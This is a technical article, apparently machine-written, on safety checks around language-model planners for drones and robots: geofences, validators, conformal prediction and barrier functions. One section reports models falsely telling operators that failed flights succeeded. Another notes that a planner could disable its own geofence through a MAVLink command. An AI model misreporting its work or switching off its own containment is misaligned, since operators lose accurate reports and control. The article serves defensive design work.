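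*Phase-Adaptive LLM Framework with Multi-Stage Validation for Construction Robot Task Allocation* (2025) gives the model more guidance with each of three retries. The last prompt contains all the earlier feedback and a template for reasoning step by step. If that fails too, the software chooses a cautious default, typically a light robot with its estimated chance of success preset to 50%. Other software shouldn't treat that figure as a measurement of how well the robot will do.

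### Delay and endless loops

A retry before take-off only makes the operator wait, but a retry during a flight uses battery power while the drone hovers. EFLUX took an average of about 430 seconds, or just over seven minutes, to plan for four robots. The ground robots in that system stop before replanning, so they use little power while they wait. A small drone could use up much of its battery hovering for that long.

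The surroundings can also change while the model is writing. PEACE rebuilds the prompt from the latest readings before each new plan. The validator needs current readings too, because a plan that was valid when the model started writing may be invalid by the time it finishes.

A robot can sometimes keep working while the model produces a new plan. In *Deciding If, When, and Where to Replan for Robust Manipulation* (Vijayakumar, Ojha and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm continues with steps that the new plan won't affect. For example, the arm might be putting mugs into a container and groceries into a cupboard when a phone is detected in the space meant for a mug. The software pauses the steps that involve the container and prompts the model for a way to deal with the phone, while the arm keeps moving groceries. If one of those moves fails, the software discards the model's answer because it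 no longer fits the situation.

To avoid unnecessary requests, their software also calls the model about a newly found object only if the object still has to go somewhere that the remaining plan doesn't cover, or if it blocks a planned step. For example, it doesn't call the model about a phone lying elsewhere on the table. The whole system completed 92.1% of its simulated tasks.

Without a limit, a model and a validator can exchange plans and rejections indefinitely. For example, the model might correct the survey height but cross the region's boundary, then fix the boundary error and return to the invalid height. Vijayakumar and colleagues allow at most 11 model calls per trial, and end the trial early if the model repeats the same answer after one retry. Detecting repeats saves time, but it wouldn't stop a model that alternates between two invalid plans unless the software compared each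 plan with all the earlier ones.

*Cybo-Waiter* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that retries a failed part of a task before getting a new plan. Each part has a time limit and a maximum number of retries. Between retries, the robot can look from another angle, locate the object again, or adjust its grip. The software sends the remaining steps back to the planner for revision only when the retries run out, and it keeps the parts the robot has already finished.

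A cap on attempts doesn't ensure that enough time remains to carry out the new plan, so *DiMuRe* (2026) also sets a minimum number of remaining steps. Its recovery planner can start only if the robot has at least 80 steps left in its budget, and each later round of planning requires at least 40. The software calls this planner at most once, for up to 32 rounds. A drone could apply the same kind of rule to battery charge and replan only if enough would remain to fly home.

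### Asking a person

An operator can say at once that "the barn" means WP4, but a system that asks constantly saves the operator little work. KnowNo, the system in *Robots That Ask For Help*, asks a person unless exactly one option is plausible. Designers choose a target success rate, and the system asks for as much help as that rate requires.

The threshold for "plausible" comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's probabilities into shortlists with a known error rate. In its basic form, it works as follows:

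1. Designers collect N example situations and label the correct option in each.
2. For each example, they calculate 1 − p, where p is the model's probability for the correct option, and sort the results from smallest to largest.
3. For a permitted error rate ε, they take the result at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, and call it q.
4. In a new situation, the software keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.

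With 400 examples and a permitted error rate of 15%, q is the 341st result. The shortlist then contains the correct option at least 85% of the time, as long as new situations come from the same mix as the examples. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong, but a worse model produces longer shortlists and more questions.

If q is 0.9, the software keeps options with a probability of at least 0.1. If the planner gives WP4 a probability of 0.75 and WP2 0.25, the software keeps both, and the drone asks the operator which one they meant.

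In tests with a kitchen robot and a target success rate of 85%, KnowNo chose a correct plan 87% of the time and asked for help in 67% of cases. Without help, the same model was right 62% of the time. KnowNo asked for more help on tasks with several steps. When a robot arm sorted food according to a person's preferences, with a target success rate of 75%, KnowNo reached 76% but asked for help at least once in 92% of trials. The success rate without help was 41%.

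The guarantee assumes that people answer correctly, that the robot can carry out the chosen action, and that the text given to the model describes the scene accurately. The robot in the kitchen chose a correct plan 87% of the time but finished the task 76% of the time, because some correct plans failed during execution.

Many of a robot's questions concern options it could have ruled out itself. *LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment* (Mullen and Manocha, 2024) multiplies the model's probability for each option by a feasibility score. In the simplest version, the score is 1 if every object the option mentions is in the scene and 0 otherwise. Another version asks a language model whether the action is possible and safe, which can lower the score for actions such as putting a metal bowl in a microwave. The method resembles SayCan's but doesn't need a separately trained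 network to estimate success.

With a real robot, using both scores together reduced the share of cases in which the robot asked for help from 63% with KnowNo to 42%, at the same 70% success rate. In simulation, the simple score alone reduced it from 30.1% to 8.9% at a 60% success rate. Mullen and Manocha found these figures by trying many thresholds, so the results show a better trade-off between success and requests for help, but don't guarantee a success rate in advance. The real robot had no arm, so a person moved the objects it selected. In simulation, having the model state whether it was certain worked almost as well at a 77% success rate.

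Feasibility scores could also help when an operator requests a waypoint that doesn't exist. Suppose the operator asks for WP9, and the model gives WP4 a probability of 0.03 and WP2 a probability of 0.01. A decoding mask would scale these up, but LAP would set WP9's score to zero and leave WP4 and WP2 below the threshold of 0.1. The shortlist would be empty, so the software could ask the operator what to do.

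A person can also do the failed step instead of answering a question. In *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026), a language model decides after a failed action whether to try again or call a remote operator. The operator takes control of the robot, completes the step and describes in ordinary language what happened. The model then plans the remaining steps from that description. If the operator reports putting a towel on one robot but put it on another, the new plan will start from a false state. The software should therefore check the report against the cameras where it can.

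### A fallback for each kind of machine

When nobody answers and the retries have run out, the machine needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the language model. A wheeled robot can usually stop, unless stopping there would block a fire exit or a narrow passage that other robots need.

A multirotor can hover, which PX4 calls Hold mode, but only while its battery lasts, so the designers have to decide what it does next. In most emergencies, PX4 holds for a set number of seconds so that the operator can take over, and then returns to the take-off point or lands. Planning software could follow the same sequence after a rejected plan, but it would have to command the hold itself, because a rejected plan does not trigger the autopilot's emergency procedures the way a low battery or a lost link does. Landing is risky because the drone may be over water, and returning is risky because the route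 may cross an area that the operator has closed since take-off.

A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so in Hold mode it circles, which takes more room than a multirotor needs. A circle with a radius of 80 m fits inside a round geofence with a radius of 100 m only if their centres are within 20 m of each other. According to PX4's guidance, operators of fixed-wing aircraft usually need to define a landing as part of the mission before they can rely on the return function.

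A fallback can let robots keep searching a building. In *Semantic Area Graph Reasoning for Multi-Robot Language-Guided Search* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o assigns each robot to a room, such as a bedroom when the task is to find a jacket left in one. Conventional software then chooses which frontiers, or edges of the explored area, the robot visits in that room. If a robot runs out of frontiers or its path is blocked, it goes to the nearest frontier it can reach. The robots also continue their current assignments between requests to the model, which take about 2.5 seconds each.

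Their system doesn't use this rule when the model's answer is unreadable, but the rule would suit that case because a robot sent to the nearest frontier is still exploring the building. However, a team that had to rely on distance alone might take about a quarter longer to find the target. In large simulated apartments, robots took 228 steps on average with the model's assignments and 282 with a conventional method that assigns frontiers by distance. The nearest frontier could also be in a room that the operator has told the robots to avoid, so the fallback needs the same restrictions as the plan it replaces.

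## Limits enforced by the vehicle's own control system

A fallback in the planning software only helps while that software is working properly. The software can crash in mid-flight, use an old copy of the geofence, or have a bug in its validator. Another program may send the drone a command that bypasses the validator. Wind can also push a drone over a boundary even when the plan is good. Engineers therefore also put limits in the autopilot, which receives every command and updates its estimate of the drone's position many times a second.

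Language models also time their actions too poorly to enforce a limit during a flight. Using DroneServer, Ramos Silva and Burke asked eleven models to hover a simulated drone for about ten seconds. Only 26 of 110 flights came within two seconds of that, and hover times ranged from 1.1 to 26.7 seconds. The models had no clock and could let time pass only by making another call, such as a request for the drone's position. On the real flights that the researchers checked against the drone's log, the autopilot had switched off the motors after landing, 1.3 to 5.0 seconds before the model's command to do so arrived.

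### Checks before a mission starts

According to PX4's *Mission Mode (Multicopter)*, the autopilot checks a mission when someone uploads it and again before the drone flies it. If any step conflicts with a geofence, the mission can't start, and a drone already in the air holds its position. Operators can also set PX4 to reject missions that lack a take-off or landing step.

If the first waypoint is too far from the take-off point, PX4 only notifies the operator, and the mission can still start. Swapping latitude and longitude near Abuja moves a waypoint about 250 km. PX4 would notify the operator of this but would not reject the mission unless the operator had also set a fence.

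ArduPilot runs safety checks before it arms a drone, that is, before it allows the motors to run. According to ArduPilot's *Pre-Arm Safety Checks*, the autopilot will not arm if fences are on but none is defined, if the sides of a polygon fence overlap, or if a fence is on and the drone doesn't know its position. It can also require the mission to include certain steps, such as a landing. Operators can disable some of these checks, although ArduPilot warns them never to do so except for tests on a workbench.

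An autopilot can catch only some of the survey drone's faults. A height of 200 m would conflict with a fence with a 30 m ceiling. But autopilots receive waypoints as coordinates, so they cannot check the name WP9, which the planning software has to look up first. An autopilot would probably also miss the bow-tie region. ArduPilot checks a fence's outline for overlapping sides, but a survey usually reaches the autopilot as a series of waypoints, each of which is valid.

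### What happens at the fence

PX4 offers two kinds of geofence. One is a cylinder around the take-off point with a maximum radius and height, and the other is a plan made of polygons and circles that the drone must stay inside or outside. PX4's *Geofence* states that both apply in every flight mode, including manual. PX4 rejects a fence plan that doesn't contain the take-off point or that a drone already in flight would immediately breach.

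The ordinary fence triggers its response, such as holding or returning, only after the drone has crossed it. For boundaries that a drone must not cross, PX4 describes a contingency geofence, a second boundary inside the first with its own response. This feature belongs to version 2.0 of the software and is off by default. The gap between the two boundaries has to give a multirotor room to stop, which takes a distance of at least

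v² / 2a

where v is the drone's maximum speed and a is its braking rate. The survey drone can fly at 15 m/s. If it brakes at 4 m/s², it needs about 28 m to stop, so the inner boundary would be 72 m from the take-off point. The farthest corner of its field is 71 m away, which leaves a metre to spare. PX4 recommends a wider gap than the formula gives, to allow for wind and errors in position, and with a wider gap the autopilot would reject the survey.

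PX4 checks a planner's waypoints more thoroughly when they are uploaded as a mission than when they are sent as single commands. For a mission, it checks the waypoints and the legs between them, though some flight controllers don't support checking the legs. For a single command to go to a place, it checks only the target. If a fence bends inwards around a farmhouse, PX4 would reject a mission with a leg over the house but accept a single command to fly to the other side. It would then respond only when the drone crossed the fence.

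PX4 also doesn't recheck an uploaded mission when someone changes the fence's radius or margin, even if the drone is flying that mission. It checks again when the operator restarts Mission mode or uploads a new mission or fence plan.

ArduPilot's fences respond in similar ways. *Inclusion and Exclusion Fences* advises operators to allow for the path the vehicle takes as it responds to a breach. A plane can't stop at the edge of a no-fly zone, so the zone on its map usually has to be much larger than the place it protects. The same page explains that a vehicle with several areas it must stay inside can fly only where they all overlap, so an operator who draws two neighbouring fields as separate areas would leave the drone nowhere to fly.

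ArduPilot's documentation also describes backup fences, which appear 20 m beyond a breached fence and trigger the response again if the drone keeps going. One user reports in the ArduPilot forum post *Geofence breach no backup fences* that they worked in version 4.5.7 but not in several later versions. Nobody has confirmed this in the post, but it is a reason to test a fence again after updating the autopilot.

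### A fence that is off or missing

On a PX4 drone, setting the maximum radius to 0 turns off the cylinder's horizontal limit. On ArduPilot, `FENCE_ENABLE` must be 1 for the fence to work, and ArduPilot's *GeoFencing* states that a polygon fence does nothing until a ground station has loaded it. ArduPilot's check before arming detects a fence that is on but undefined, but it does not flag one that is off, so the drone can cross the intended boundary without warning.

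Planning software can fail to detect that a drone has no active geofence because ArduPilot and PX4 use different names for their settings. A program that reads `FENCE_ENABLE` before take-off will not find it on a PX4 drone, whose fence settings begin with `GF_`. If the program treats a missing setting as harmless, it will let a drone with no active fence take off.

A switch on the remote control or a MAVLink command can also turn off an ArduPilot fence during flight. A planner that can send any MAVLink command can therefore turn off the fence meant to contain it. Designers can prevent this by leaving that command out of the planner's list of skills.

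A geofence left over from another site can be more dangerous than no geofence. ArduPilot planes can turn the fence on automatically at take-off, and one possible response to a breach is to fly to the centre of the fence. If the other site's fence is still in memory, the plane is outside it from the start and may set off for that site.

### DroneServer's second fence

Because an autopilot's fence can be off without anyone noticing, Ramos Silva and Burke gave DroneServer its own. DroneServer runs on a computer between the language model and the autopilot, so its checks work even if the model ignores its instructions, but they are not on the aircraft. Each command goes through the same steps in the same order:

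1. Authenticate the program that sent the command.
2. Check the drone's state.
3. Classify the command by how dangerous it is.
4. Check that the sender has permission to use this kind of command.
5. Check that the sender isn't making too many requests.
6. For dangerous commands, check for a single-use confirmation code.
7. Check that heights, speeds and coordinates are within limits.
8. Check the target against the server's geofence.
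9. Check preconditions, such as whether the drone is in the air.
10. Send the command to the autopilot.
11. Record the decision in a log.

When a command fails a check, the server refuses it, names the rule and suggests a remedy. The server also blocks a command if the checking code has an error. Before uploading a mission with several waypoints, the server checks the whole mission against its fence.

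When telemetry (the stream of readings from the drone) stops or is out of date, the server still accepts commands to land, return, hold position or make an emergency stop, because rejecting every command would leave the drone in the air with no way to bring it down. It rejects commands to arm the drone, take off, fly to a new place or start a mission until current readings arrive.

DroneServer also monitors the missions it manages, without involving the model. It sends the drone home when the battery falls to 25% and lands it at 10%. A unit error nearly disabled this protection. The documentation for the software library that supplies the battery reading lists it as a fraction between 0 and 1, so the server's thresholds were 0.25 and 0.10. With ArduPilot, the library returned a percentage, such as 77.0 instead of 0.77. That reading would almost never fall to 0.25, so the drone would have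 kept flying. Ramos Silva and Burke found the mismatch, and the server now converts the reading before checking it against the thresholds.

### Testing the fence

To test the fence, the researchers asked eleven models to fly a simulated drone to a point 50 km north. Each model received the request five times with ArduPilot and five times with PX4. In 48 of the 110 trials, the model declined and sent no command. In the other 62, it tried to make the flight and the server blocked it, so no drone left the permitted area.

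All 110 trials used the same request, which was far outside the fence, so they give little evidence about harder cases such as a route that cuts across a corner. The server's fence also limits only horizontal position, so a separate rule has to limit height. In a test with a real drone flying in a netted cage, the server rejected a target 30 m outside the fence, and the drone held its position and then landed normally.

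The checks were fast, taking a median of 0.12 milliseconds over 80,551 calls and no more than 0.21 milliseconds in 95% of them. Logging each decision took about another millisecond. By comparison, a model's command took a median of 211 milliseconds to reach the server and return a result with ArduPilot, and 377 milliseconds with PX4.

The researchers also wrote 29 safety tests, and the server responded as specified in all of them. Four tests required the server to allow the command, so a server that blocked everything would have failed. But the people who built the server wrote the tests, and six of the 29 check that faults found in an earlier review haven't returned. Ramos Silva and Burke acknowledge that the tests cover only the cases they thought of. No outside group has tried to defeat the server.

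### Failed flights reported as successes

A server that blocks dangerous commands can still give the model false information. Ramos Silva and Burke scored 1,037 trials, nearly all simulated, by comparing recorded flight data with the task. An ordinary trial passed only if the data showed that the drone had completed the task. A trial with a request to fly 50 km passed if either the model or the server prevented the flight. By these rules, 123 trials failed. In 62 of them, the model told the operator that it had succeeded, and in 30 of those 62, it was repeating a success message written by the server.

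The most common failure, in 20 trials, came from a movement command that returned "success" as soon as the autopilot accepted it. The model then sent its next command before the drone had arrived. The command's description included an instruction to check for arrival, but the models did not check and reported all 20 flights as successes. In another 16 trials, a server fault left parts of an uploaded mission unflown, but the server still reported the mission complete. In 10 of these trials, the model repeated this to the operator.

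The models could sometimes have noticed the contradiction. One said its mission was complete in the same message that gave the drone's position as 1,209 m from the launch point. But in 18 failed trials where the server's replies made the error clear, no model claimed success, so the models' reports were apparently more accurate when the server's messages were.

Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that the software that tracks a mission should also report on it. They corrected the server and repeated the affected trials. This removed many of the false messages, but some PX4 missions still failed because the drone took off and never left its launch point.

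Long missions show a similar difference between keeping track of a flight and supervising one. In one simulated test, a script started a 37.8-minute survey and then lost its connection for four minutes, but the drone continued and completed all 19 steps. When language models supervised a long survey, three of nine trials succeeded. The comparison is inexact because the routes differed and the 37.8-minute flight involved no language model.

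Failures were much rarer on short flights with the best models. With ArduPilot, the eleven models completed between 76% and 100% of trials on six ordinary missions, and eight of them completed at least 90%. With PX4, the range was 60% to 100%. Models from five companies each flew two real drones through a task the models hadn't seen before, though some needed several attempts.

### Twenty metres above what?

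Suppose an operator asks for a height of 20 m above the take-off point, and the take-off point is 150 m above sea level. The planner writes 20, which is within the drone's range of 5 to 30 m. If the next program interprets the number as height above sea level, the target is

20 − 150 = −130 m

relative to the take-off point, or 130 m underground. A schema check would accept the number, and so would a range check that looks only at the 20. The drone would descend into the ground while trying to reach its target.

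Ramos Silva and Burke found that mix-ups over how height is measured had turned "20 m above home" into an underground target five times in DroneServer's code. In one case, this happened because the autopilot resets its zero height to wherever it last armed, so the same number meant a different height. Some drone software also measures position downwards, so 20 m above the starting point is −20, and a missing minus sign puts the target 20 m below it.

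To catch the fault, the checking software has to convert the height to a known frame before applying the limits. Here it would convert the target to −130 m and reject it for being below 5 m. The conversion has to use the same frame as the autopilot, or the drone will fly to a different height from the one the software approved.

The size of the error depends on the elevation of the take-off point. If it is only 5 m above sea level, the same mistake sends the drone to 15 m instead of 20 m. That height is within the limits even after conversion, so no check fails and the drone flies the survey too low.

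Height limits can be misleading even when every program uses the same frame. DeltaQuad, a drone manufacturer, warns that its fence measures maximum height from the take-off point, not from the ground below the drone. If a hill rises 25 m above the take-off point, a drone flying level at 20 m will hit it without exceeding a 30 m limit.

### Slowing down before the fence

The fences described so far give the drone full speed until it reaches a boundary. A control barrier function reduces the permitted speed as the drone gets closer. Let h be the distance to the fence, so that the drone is inside as long as h is at least zero. The rule limits how fast h may shrink:

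dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the distance changes, and α is a constant that the designers choose. If the drone flies straight at the fence at speed v, the distance shrinks at that speed, so dh/dt = −v and the rule becomes

v ≤ αh

Suppose the survey drone is 90 m from its take-off point, which puts it 10 m from the fence, and α is 0.5 per second. The highest permitted approach speed is 0.5 × 10 = 5 m/s, so if the plan sets a speed of 8 m/s, the software reduces it to 5 m/s. At 4 m from the fence, the limit is 2 m/s. If the drone starts 10 m from the fence and always flies at the limit, it will be 3.7 m away after two seconds and 1.4 m away after four, and in theory it will never reach the fence.

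The software that applies the rule changes the command as little as possible. It restricts only movement towards the fence, so if a command combines 8 m/s towards the fence with 3 m/s along it, the software reduces the first speed to 5 m/s and leaves the second unchanged. A barrier function's limit depends on where the drone is, whereas PEACE's safety layer clips heights to a fixed band.

A barrier function can keep the drone safe while the mission fails. If the planner chooses a target beyond the fence, the drone slows as it approaches the fence, and after ten seconds it is about 7 cm away and almost stationary. It never reaches the target, so planning software that waits for arrival will wait until the battery runs low. The control software should therefore report that it has changed the command.

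The calculation also assumes that the drone can slow down as quickly as the rule requires. A drone that follows the speed limit has to brake at αv. At 5 m/s this is 2.5 m/s², which the survey drone can manage if it can brake at up to 4 m/s². At its top speed of 15 m/s, the rule would require 7.5 m/s², more than that braking capacity allows.

At that speed, the limit starts to apply 30 m from the fence. The drone needs 28 m to stop, so it would barely stay inside even if it braked at full strength immediately. A 0.2-second delay in braking would add 3 m and carry the drone about a metre past the fence. With α at 0.25, the limit would apply from 60 m and require braking at 3.75 m/s², which the drone can do. But the drone could then approach at only 2.5 m/s when 10 m away, which would slow any work near the fence.

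### Removing the predictive controller

A predictive controller plans further ahead than a simple barrier function. It uses a model of the vehicle's motion to predict the effects of different command sequences over a short period, chooses the best one, carries out the first part, then recalculates. This lets it steer around an obstacle as well as slow down in front of it.

Researchers at the University of Texas at Arlington tested how much this layer contributes in simulated flights with a PX4 quadrotor. The language model received a description of the drone's state and the objects around it, and chose one manoeuvre at a time from a small set. It also declared which objects were obstacles, and a predictive controller planned a path around them. When the researchers turned off the controller, the software sent the target position directly to the autopilot, and the drone hit the obstacle even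 though the model had declared it correctly.

To make the flight safe, some part of the system has to turn a correct statement about an obstacle into a safe path. The controller depended on the language model to identify obstacles, so it couldn't be expected to avoid one that the model overlooked. It planned only horizontal movement and treated the distance to an obstacle as a soft constraint, so getting too close added a penalty to a path but didn't rule it out. As a side effect, the drone sometimes stopped slightly away from its target, and the language model then chose another manoeuvre to correct this.

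### When the position or the map is wrong

A fence limits the drone's position as estimated by the autopilot, which may differ from its actual position. If the estimate is wrong by 3 m, a drone that appears to be 10 m from the fence may be only 7 m away. The barrier function with α at 0.5 would then permit 5 m/s instead of 3.5 m/s, and the drone could end up 3 m outside the fence while its estimated position was at the boundary. Designers can allow for this by moving the software's boundary inwards by the largest error they expect.

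The fence can't work if the drone loses its position. According to ArduPilot's *Cylindrical Fence*, a copter turns off the fence if it loses its GPS position and detects that its position estimate has failed. If it was flying autonomously with the fence on, it also lands, because it might otherwise travel far outside the fence. In the same situation, PX4 tries to return to the take-off point, lands if it lacks the position data to return, and descends if it has no position estimate.

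Height readings can be wrong without the autopilot detecting a failure. On one of the real drones that Ramos Silva and Burke flew, nearby electronics had warmed the barometer, which measures height from air pressure, by about 10 °C. At take-off, air from the propellers cooled it, and each degree of cooling made the drone appear to climb by 0.5 to 0.9 m. The controller lowered the drone to compensate, while every display showed a steady height. If the barometer cooled by the full 10 °C, the drone would sink by 5 to 9 m, and a minimum height of 5 m would offer no protection because the reading would never fall below 5 m.

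A drone's protection against obstacles depends on what its sensors have detected. Gorpynich (2026), in *I gave Claude a $100 drone and some instructions*, describes a small indoor drone that Claude directed towards a picture on a wall. Software outside the model estimated distances from each camera image and refused any move that would end less than 0.35 m from a detected obstacle. The camera faced forwards, and the drone's only other sensor measured its height. If Claude had told the drone to fly backwards towards a wall that had never appeared in an image, the software would have had no distance to check and would not have refused the move.
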